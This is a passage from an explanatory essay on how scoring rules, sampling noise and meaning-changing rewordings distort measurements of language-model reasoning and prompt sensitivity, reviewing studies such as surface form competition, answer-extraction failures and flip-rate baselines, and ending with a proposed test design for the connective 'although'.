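which is 1 when C and B are equal and close to 0 when one is much larger. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) It then makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, more so when B is ahead. This can be a strong push. If "So" and "But" both start at a probability of 0.4, the default settings change the odds to more than nine to one in favour of "So".

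PathCal needs no extra training or samples and adds negligible computation. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics tests. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other, and the traces became shorter in 18. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 85.5% to 87.4% with traces 10% shorter. It gained 10.0 points on each of the two AIME tests, but that is only three of 30 problems in a single run. The consistency across models and tests is better evidence than any single gain.

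It is less clear that the method works for the reason that inspired it. On AIME 2025, forcing "But" had come out 10.3 points ahead when the outcome was open. PathCal pushes the same model towards "So" when the two words compete, yet its score on that test rose. The two situations are not identical, since the words can compete even when the answer is settled, but the gain doesn't confirm the earlier result. Shorter traces may explain part of the gain, because the 7-billion-parameter model had a limit of 8,192 tokens and averaged 5,606 on AIME 2025 without PathCal. Counting the traces that hit the limit with and without PathCal would show how much of the gain came from finishing in time.

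## How scoring methods create or hide an effect

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) tests reasoning about everyday cause and effect. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) turned the questions into unfinished sentences by adding "because" when the answer is a cause and "so" when it is an effect. One sentence begins "The bar closed because" and can end with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The second ending is right, since bars usually close at a fixed time, but GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability. A test that takes the most probable ending as the model's answer would record a failure of causal reasoning, even though the same model gets the question right under a different scoring method.

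### Wordings that compete for probability

A person taking the test chooses between two ideas, while a language model spreads its probability over every possible string of words, including many that express the right idea but are not among the options. "It was 3 AM" shares probability with strings such as "it was 3:30AM" and "it was closing time". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, the question is what a person could use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not an option, so the option "puddle" may score higher.

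A wrong ending can also get the highest score because it is common after the word "because", whatever the first half of the sentence says. Being crowded, for example, is a reason for many things.

The proposed correction measures how much the premise raises the probability of each answer:

score = P(answer | premise and connective) / P(answer | connective alone)

Here is how it works for the bar, with invented probabilities.

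| Ending | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| it was 3 AM | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 20 |

The plain probability of "it was crowded" is four times that of the right answer, "it was 3 AM". But "it was crowded" is already fairly likely after "because" alone, and the premise only doubles its probability. The premise makes "it was 3 AM" 20 times as likely, so the corrected score for the right answer is ten times as high.

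The same problem affects any experiment that replaces a connective and compares plain probabilities. Some endings are more common after "because" than after "so" even without a premise, which accounts for part of the shift. To remove that part, the experimenter has to compute the denominator separately for each connective.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring methods on 16 question sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The correction gave the best or joint best result on 62 to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 33.2% to 58.0% without changing the model.

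### Reversing cause and effect

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA sentences. They scored each option by the probability the model assigned to "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so". The scored words are the same for both options, so neither can lose because its wording is unusual. In the original version, replacing "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20. In the reversed version, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

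The table shows accuracy on the whole test.

| Parameters | Original, plain | Original, corrected | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 350 million | 67.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| 760 million | 69.8% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
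| 175 billion | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

The paper concludes that surface form competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse than corrected scoring, but its results support this only weakly. The reversal, which removes the competition, should have raised the plain scores. It did so in only four of the eight models, and the largest model did slightly worse. On average, the correction raised scores by 2.9 points and the reversal by 0.7.

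Reversing a sentence also swaps "because" for "so" and can make it sound less natural, which may have lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. The test therefore can't show whether competition has a small effect or a large one partly hidden by the awkward sentences.

### When the correction lowers accuracy

The correction did worse than plain probabilities on some tests from the start. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, the largest GPT-3 scored 57.6% with plain probabilities and 53.5% with the correction. It scored 77.2% when the log-probability was averaged over the tokens of each ending, which removes the advantage of short endings.

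Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six GPT-3-era models on three multiple-choice tests. The correction always helped when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also listed the options, the correction generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, which were both instruction-tuned and did best with the options listed.

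Listing the options tells the model which wordings to use, so little probability goes to other strings. Competition cannot change the answer if

1 − total probability of the options < gap between the top two options

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if it all went to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, so competition between synonyms cannot have changed which option wins. The correction still penalises any answer that is right for many questions, because such an answer is likely even without the premise.

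*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses the correction for three tests, including OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. It does not use it for yes-or-no questions, on the grounds that a model should produce such common words without help. Omitting the correction is reasonable for measuring what a model would answer, but it can hide the effect of a connective. Suppose that the right answer is "no" after "because" and "yes" after "although", and that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. It answers "yes" both times and scores 50%, the same as a model that ignores the connective, even though it gives "yes" a probability 0.3 higher when "yes" is right.

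Brubaker and colleagues compared "Yes" with "No" in this way for most of their models, so some of the chance-level scores on concession could hide such a shift. A fixed preference for "yes" would not explain the scores below 50% when "although" came first.

No scoring rule is right for every test, and the choice affects the results. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three rules picked the same option only 58 to 63% of the time. The study fixed its main rule in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the result they want.

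### Right answers that the scoring program misses

Letting the model write its answer avoids competition between wordings, but a program then has to find the answer in the text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that this step went wrong in its own tests of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the models scored 71 to 90% when the prompt asked for an answer directly, but 9.8 to 19.8% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

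Guessing among four options would give 25%, so scores this low suggest a fault in the test. The program accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. A last line such as "The answer is B" therefore counted as wrong.

Karmakar and Chatterjee repaired the scoring in two ways. They searched the saved replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B". Separately, they added the words "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model choose one of the four letters.

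| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning, original rule | Reasoning, phrase search | Reasoning, added letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

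The phrase search recovered (75.5 − 14.2) / (79.6 − 14.2) ≈ 94% of the average loss, and the added letter recovered all of it. Only the phrase search changes nothing but the scoring, since the added letter requires another prediction from the model. But both start from the same written reasoning, which was evidently much better than the first scores indicated.

The phrase search still had trouble with Qwen, which sometimes repeated a letter over and over. A third program, which searched backwards through the reply for a standalone letter, gave scores between 47% and 71%. The measured harm from asking these models to reason first was therefore severe, moderate or almost zero, depending on the program.

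Scoring may explain only part of another effect in the study. Putting the instruction before a short text, instead of next to the place for the answer, lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points when the models classified news topics or the sentiment of film reviews. It made little difference on the two reasoning tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may continue a short text instead of classifying it. If so, some of the points could again have been lost to replies without a usable label. The study applied the two repairs only to ARC-Challenge, so they don't show whether this happened in the classification tasks.

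### How much prompt sensitivity is left

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier studies reported. They gave seven models, the newest from early 2025, questions from six tests in 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, option labels and reply format. For five of the tests, they scored answers both by conventional rules and by having another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

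For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the templates was 28 points with the conventional method and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Stable rankings do not always require a language model, since on MATH a program that recognises equivalent formulas produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

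On the multiple-choice tests, however, the two methods differ in what they score as well as in how strict they are. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge scored replies that the model had written. One template requires the answer to take the form "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, so comparing bare options at the start of the reply does not test the answer in the required format. The greater stability may come from letting the models write out their answers, from the more flexible judge, or from both.

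Su and colleagues also scored their open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the differences they found between delimiters might shrink if those models wrote out their answers instead.

Hua and colleagues' own data show that some sensitivity remains. They had people judge whether the replies to 50 questions from each test were correct. The verdict was the same for all 12 templates on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the other 24 GPQA questions, Gemma was right with some templates and wrong with others. Random sampling does not explain these differences, because the models always picked the most probable token. However, a question counts as inconsistent even if only one of its 12 replies was judged differently from the rest.

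Using a model as the judge also adds variation, because its verdicts can depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". A judge's verdicts agreed less often across the two wordings than when the same prompt was repeated unchanged. The average difference was 5.7 percentage points for factual statements and 18.1 for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Reducing the five ratings to "high" and "low" cut the difference for coherence to 7.4 points, so much of it came from the number of possible answers.

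Newer models were affected too. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 points on factual statements and 18.0 on coherence, and Kimi K3 lost 4.4 and 7.2. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because its prompt included the correct answer.

### Running the same prompt twice

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Even with the randomness turned off, the computers that run a model may not reproduce its output exactly. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is

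2p(1 − p)

If a model gives one of two answers with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time. An experimenter who edits the prompt between runs and finds a flip rate of 42% on such questions therefore has no evidence that the edit did anything. The experiment needs a baseline, the flip rate between two runs of the unedited prompt. Abedin and colleagues' study of random punctuation marks lacked one.

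Subtracting the baseline can also make a real effect look small. If an edit changes the probability of a correct answer from *p* to *q*, the expected flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates, one for each version of the prompt, leaves

(p − q)²

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.5 on every question, so accuracy falls by 20 points. The original and edited prompts then differ in correctness 50% of the time (the flip rate), but two runs of the same prompt also differ 46% of the time on average (the repeat rate), so the excess is only 4 points. If a model instead always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the edit turns that answer from right to wrong on 20% of all questions, accuracy still falls by 20 points, but the excess is 20 points.

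The coherence ratings show how misleading this difference can be. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time the prompt was repeated and 67% of the time after rewording, a loss of 33 points. GLM-5.2, a newer model, gave the same rating 67% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 62% after rewording. It lost only 5 points because its ratings already varied when the prompt was repeated, and they were no more consistent than Llama's after rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when a judge's agreement with itself on repeated prompts is below 90%.

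Repeat runs matter even more when researchers try many edits and count a question as failed if any version produces an error. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten runs, even if the question is never edited. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allowed for this by running the original questions as many times as its automated attack ran altered ones. The altered questions still caused more failures in both models tested, which had 1 and 8 billion parameters. Many of the failures also recurred when the researchers ran the altered questions five more times.

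### Comparing one edit with another

An effect can exceed sampling noise and still have little to do with the property the researchers meant to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

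They then tested four kinds of edit on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with three questions about each of 100 medical cases. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, model and question, the edit had a larger effect than repeated runs, but in only two of those was the effect also larger than that of a paraphrase. The comparison can detect obvious effects, since swapping the gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model. With only 100 cases, though, it could miss modest ones.

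The control edit should be about as large as the edit under study. On one of the questions, the smaller Llama's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. For a swap of "because" and "although", a suitable control would be another single-word change in the same place, such as "because" to "since" where both give a reason. Park and Lei's swaps within a class of connectives were an imperfect control of this kind.

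Counting changed answers can also miss an effect that is visible in the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently shifted the model's scores towards "nurse", by about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. This shift was usually too small to change the answer because the model strongly favoured one profession in most cases.

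## When a shift in the answer counts as a reasoning failure

When a small change in wording changes a model's answer, researchers often conclude that the model does not really reason. A genuine reasoner, according to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, "would return the same answer" if only the surface of a prompt changed. Written out in full, this argument from fragility has three premises and a conclusion:

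1. A system that reasons responds only to the content of a problem.
2. The edit changed the problem's form but not its content.
3. The edit changed the model's answer.
4. Therefore, the model does not reason.

At most, the premises support this conclusion for the one problem tested. A model could reason about school mathematics and still guess about verb aspect. Showing that the edit caused the change also requires repeating the run and checking the scoring, because the scoring alone can create or hide an effect.

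Consistent answers don't prove that a model is reasoning. A model that always picks the event mentioned first, or that treats every "was V-ing" as "V-ed", will give consistent answers that are often wrong.

### Whether the meaning stayed the same

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". In one question, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the model has to say whether it is probable that he will be there. The researchers also negated the questions in two ways, with "Is it incorrect that it is probable…?" and "Is it not correct that it is probable…?" Logically, the two forms are equivalent, and the right answer to both is no. In conversation, however, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement, like "Isn't it true that…?", so a listener who thinks he will probably be there says yes.

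The table shows the accuracy of four models. The last column shows the score each model would get if the "not" questions counted as invitations to agree, which reverses the correct answers to those questions.

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" | "not" questions, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
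| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

With the answers reversed, the first three models do at least as well on the "not" questions as on the others. A habit of saying yes does not explain this, because the same number of yeses given at random would have scored only 58 to 66%. These three models seem to have answered a different question fairly well, although Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity confuses models. The edit therefore changed the meaning, at least for many English speakers.

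This explanation does not cover every question containing "not". "Is it not probable that…?" can also invite agreement, yet accuracy on it averaged 56.5% across all models, about the same as for most other negated forms, compared with 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?" The results also describe quick answers, because the researchers switched off written reasoning wherever they could.

It can be just as hard to tell whether an edit meant to change the correct answer did so. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They made up to ten successive edits to each problem and ran the resulting programs on the original tests. If a program still passed, they concluded that the model had solved the old problem instead of the new one.

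One kind of edit swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the programs the models then wrote failed the original tests, so the models seemed to have ignored the change in almost half the cases. The models with extra reasoning were no more responsive to such edits.

The 54% is an uncertain measure of how often the models detected the change. Some programs would have failed anyway, because the models failed to solve about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems. Others may have passed because the edit did not change the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 made the word swaps, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not write new tests to check the effect. Another set of edits replaced ordinary words with jargon. In a problem about counting the segments of a text, "non-space characters" became "non-space phonemes", but splitting the text at its spaces is still a sensible solution.

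The prompts contained a second clue, the name of the function the model had to write. If the name mentions a maximum and the edited text asks for a minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name is not obviously making a mistake. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that failed the original tests rose to 66%.

The name also helps to explain their most striking result, that 85% of programs still passed after the researchers had deleted 90% of the problem text. With a neutral name, the figure was 65%. (The amount deleted is itself unclear. The paper describes removing 10% of the remaining text at each of ten steps, which would delete only about 65% in total.)

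### How far answers move when the meaning holds

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* measured how far the scores of 23 models fell when a test was reworded without changing its meaning. On MMLU, changes in sentence structure, such as from active to passive, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 7.72. GPT-5-mini, for example, lost 1.8 points when the sentence structure changed and 9.3 when synonyms were used.

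The larger loss probably comes partly from changes of meaning. In the paper's example, a question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewriting model changed the right option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", although the researchers had told it to keep technical terms. A student who knows these theories could fail to recognise them under the new names.

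The study's results on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, also support this explanation. The researchers kept the answer itself unchanged. Synonyms then lowered the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. Synonyms tended to lower larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU, but less on SQuAD. One reason for the MMLU result is that the smallest models' scores had little room to fall, since Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% before any edit.

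These are net losses, whereas *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports flip rates. The researchers applied each of 17 kinds of edit to about 100 examples. People checked whether the right answer had changed, and the researchers updated it where necessary. The table gives the flip rates in per cent, first for GPT-5 and then for DeepSeek-R1. For finding names in a text, it gives average changes in score instead.

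| Edit | Who a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following instructions | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| punctuation | 2.0 / 4.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 8.1 / 12.1 | 7.8 / 15.0 |
| connectives added, changed or removed | 9.0 / 11.0 | – | – | 6.3 / 8.7 |
| active to passive | 9.5 / 15.8 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 15.0 | 8.3 / 11.3 |
| casual style | 14.0 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 9.0 / 11.0 | 7.4 / 10.9 |
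| negation | 22.4 / 30.6 | 7.0 / 9.0 | 23.0 / 23.0 | 10.5 / 15.2 |

When models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, natural rewording changed more results than stray punctuation did. Averaged over the study's eight models, switching to the passive changed 26.2% of results, and punctuation changed 2.5%. When the task was finding names, however, punctuation mattered about as much as a change of style, and capitalization, which often marks names in English, mattered more than either.

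Negation had the largest effect in the table, and it usually changes the meaning. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, which leaves 17 students who are not on the team. If the sentence instead gives the share who are *not* on the team, the answer is 7. A model that answers 17 both times has missed the change in meaning, an error that Otmakhova and colleagues attribute to memorised problems. The argument from fragility does not apply to this kind of error.

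GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 generated their answers partly at random, and the study did not rerun the unedited questions to measure how often answers change by chance. Its lowest flip rates give a rough upper limit for this noise. In mathematics, GPT-5's flip rate was zero for two kinds of edit, so chance is unlikely to explain its 7% rate for negation. On names, DeepSeek-R1's rate never fell below 8.2%, so much of its apparent fragility there could be noise.

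Rewording can also help. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Some rewrites split the problem into smaller goals, some presented it as a different kind of task, and some stripped it down to its structure. Eight models solved an average of 56.0% of the problems in their original wording. The average rises to 83.6% if a problem counts as solved when the original or any rewrite leads to the right answer.

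This gain partly reflects the number of attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 43.7% on the original problems, and 54.8% when it needed only one correct answer in six attempts. It reached 60.3% with the original and five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and a stored set of the special rewrites. Extra attempts could therefore explain about a third of the 32-point gain from 43.7% to 76.0%.

The effect of a rewrite depended on the type of problem. Splitting a problem into goals raised accuracy on classification by 16.7 points, while presenting it as a different kind of task lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. On held-out problems, a language model that chose rewrites without evidence about what worked lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on the problems it rewrote, but one that used the earlier results raised it by 11.0 points.

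In both of the paper's detailed examples, the rewrite may have changed the meaning. One problem asks for a program that adds an item to a list, which could mean changing the list or returning a new one. The rewrite seems to remove this ambiguity by asking what the list should look like afterwards, and the model then returns a new list, as the test requires. In the other example, the rewrite adds details to a story about blame at work, and the model's answer goes from correct to wrong. Splitting a problem into goals also does some of the planning for the model, so a better score afterwards is not due to form alone.

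### Whether people do any better

If reasoning means responding only to content, people often fail to reason. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. People chose the right completion 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model, did about as well as people.

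Changing one word could turn an easy question into a hard one. When Ali turned on the stove with soup on it, people and models correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the right answer was "colder", but both often still chose "warmer". The kind of food also affected the answers, though it should not have. With coffee on the table, 79% of people chose "colder", compared with less than 1% for stew.

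Carelessness does not fully explain these mistakes. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that a second group had answered wrongly, people tended to make the same mistake again, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two attempts. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

The models' errors resembled people's to varying degrees. Across the 11 types of scenario, each asked in two ways, Gemma 4 12B's results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. On a later set of scenarios that differed only in a detail such as coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40. The models that did best, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, resembled people least because they avoided many human mistakes.

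Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the similarity inside the open models. They tested attention heads, which they call "neurons", and compared how each head affected the answer after two kinds of change. The first kind leaves the right answer the same, such as replacing "The painting is North of Ali" with "The mountain is North of Ali". The second kind changes the right answer, such as replacing "North" with "South". They classed heads that responded more to the first kind as content-sensitive and heads that responded more to the second as abstract.

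Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than switching off the abstract heads did. Switching off the abstract heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The result held when the researchers combined 15 models. They conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns.

The position of the heads suggests another explanation, because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. The randomly chosen heads came from the whole network, so they do not control for this, but random heads from the same layers would. The experiment also could not include human brains or the two best models, whose internal workings the researchers could not inspect, and these may make similar errors through different mechanisms.

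Defenders of the first premise could reply that people who got the stew question wrong were not reasoning when they answered it. That reply is consistent, but "does not reason" then describes one answer rather than a general inability, since the same people can presumably still work out that food cools on a table.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker's knowledge of a language makes possible, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. For models, the distinction is between having the means to solve a problem and using them on a particular prompt.

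A wrong answer is direct evidence only about a model's performance. Using it as evidence about competence, as in the argument from fragility, requires further support. Right answers call for the same caution, because a model can reach them through a shortcut.

People can also use the distinction to excuse any error as a slip. To avoid this, anyone who claims that a model has the competence has to predict when its errors will disappear, which might happen when the model writes out its reasoning or when the problem is clearer. If the errors persist under all such conditions, the claim loses its support.

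Studdiford and Lupyan argue that the human errors are too regular to be slips, and the retest does make lapses of attention an unlikely cause. But a limit on performance can also cause regular errors. A person who can hold only three facts in mind will fail on the same four-fact problems every time, even if each step is easy.

### Three explanations for the same errors

Pattern matching means a model's answer depends on how the whole prompt resembles earlier examples, including in details that should not matter. If models work this way, their errors should stay the same when the prompt is repeated and vary with the subject matter. The best evidence for this is the contrast between coffee and stew, together with the programs that solved the familiar problem after the wording changed.

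Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, found that probability explains little of how well models do. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that models do well on probable text and badly on improbable text. They expressed the same information in two ways, as in "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". Either sentence implies that John is reading if Jane isn't watching, and that Jane is watching if John isn't reading. The table shows accuracy on these valid arguments, including versions with "may" and "must".

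| | "or" | "if not", forwards (Jane isn't watching) | "if not", backwards (John isn't reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 77% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% | 87% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| People | 69% | 90% | 63% |

For the open models, Wang and Shi averaged the relative probability of the right answer instead of counting answers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In a statistical analysis of ten open models, the logical form of an argument helped to predict accuracy even after they allowed for the text's perplexity, which is a measure of how improbable it is:

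perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token, in nats)

Perplexity correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.09). Replacing ordinary phrases with nonsense such as "sweeping prandates" raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30, but the differences between logical forms largely remained.

Something about the structure of an argument therefore affects the models' answers, beyond how familiar its words are. This is evidence against the simplest kind of pattern matching, but the models could still be matching more abstract patterns. The analysis also covers only valid arguments, for which the right answer is always yes, so a form could seem easy just because it makes models answer yes more often.

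Another explanation is that the model can reason but does not always apply what it knows. If so, its errors should vary between runs or become less frequent when it has more time or a clearer problem. The best evidence is that GPT-4o-mini solved many more problems with the special rewrites than with repeated attempts at the original. The small losses from changes in sentence structure also fit this explanation. But some rewrites included part of the reasoning, which counts against it.

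Finally, a model may be making sensible use of pragmatic cues, the hints that listeners take from how and why someone says something. The clearest case is how Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 reply to "Is it not correct that…?" The soup questions may be another, because a storyteller normally has a reason to mention that Ali turned on the stove, so a reader may assume that the soup is on its way there. Wang and Shi's "or" is similarly ambiguous, since many people understand it as "one or the other but not both".

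This explanation predicts that people will shift in the same direction as models, and that the shift will be smaller when the instructions specify the strict reading. It does not easily explain why a model's score depends on the delimiter between solved examples.

### A test design for "although"

One experiment could separate these explanations for a single connective. It would start from a sentence of the kind Brubaker and colleagues used, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", and the question "Are wugs leafy vegetables?" Replacing "although" with "even though", or "because" with "since", keeps the meaning. As in the original test, switching between a concessive and a causal connective reverses the correct answer, and so does switching between "hate" and "love".

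Two relations, two wordings and two verbs give a set of eight versions. The researchers would write 200 such sets, using ten different properties in place of "leafy vegetables", and run every version twice. They would score the model's written answers and, separately, the probability it gives to "yes". They could use the share of "yes" answers in 20 runs instead if a company does not release probabilities. People would answer the same questions with the same instructions, each seeing only one version from a set.

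Three rates then summarise the written answers:

- The repeat rate is the share of answers that change when the same prompt runs again.
- The wording rate is the share that change between "although" and "even though", or between "because" and "since".
- The reversal rate is the share that change between "although" and "because", or between "even though" and "since".

A model that understood every sentence would have rates of 0, 0 and 100%. With 200 independent pairs, a wording rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The table shows five invented models with very simple behaviour.

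| Behaviour | Repeat rate | Wording rate | Reversal rate | Sets with all eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers from "love" or "hate" alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: always says yes, but gives "yes" a higher probability when it is right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C: is right 90% of the time, with random errors | 18% | 18% | 82% | 43% |
| D: is right for five properties, uses "love" or "hate" for the rest | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
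| E: is right except after "even though" | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Models A and B have the same rates but differ under the second scoring method. B's probabilities move in the right direction when the connective changes, while A's change with the verb but not with the connective.

C and D get a similar share of complete sets right, but for different reasons. C's answers vary as much between identical runs as between wordings, which supports the noisy-access explanation. Taking the most common of five answers would raise C's accuracy from 90% to about 99%. D's errors never change on a repeat run and depend on the property, as they would if D matched patterns tied to particular subjects. Real models will probably mix these behaviours, and a difference between two flip rates can understate an effect, so the researchers should also compare accuracy for each wording and property.

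For E, the human answers matter most. If people also change their answers after "even though", ordinary readers do not treat the two wordings as equivalent, and E may be responding to a pragmatic cue. Another run with instructions to use the strict reading would test this. If people give the expected answers after both wordings, and E still makes errors when it writes out its reasoning, the edit caused the errors without changing the meaning. That would be good evidence that E does not use the meaning of "even though" when it answers these questions, but its correct answers after "although" would still need an explanation.
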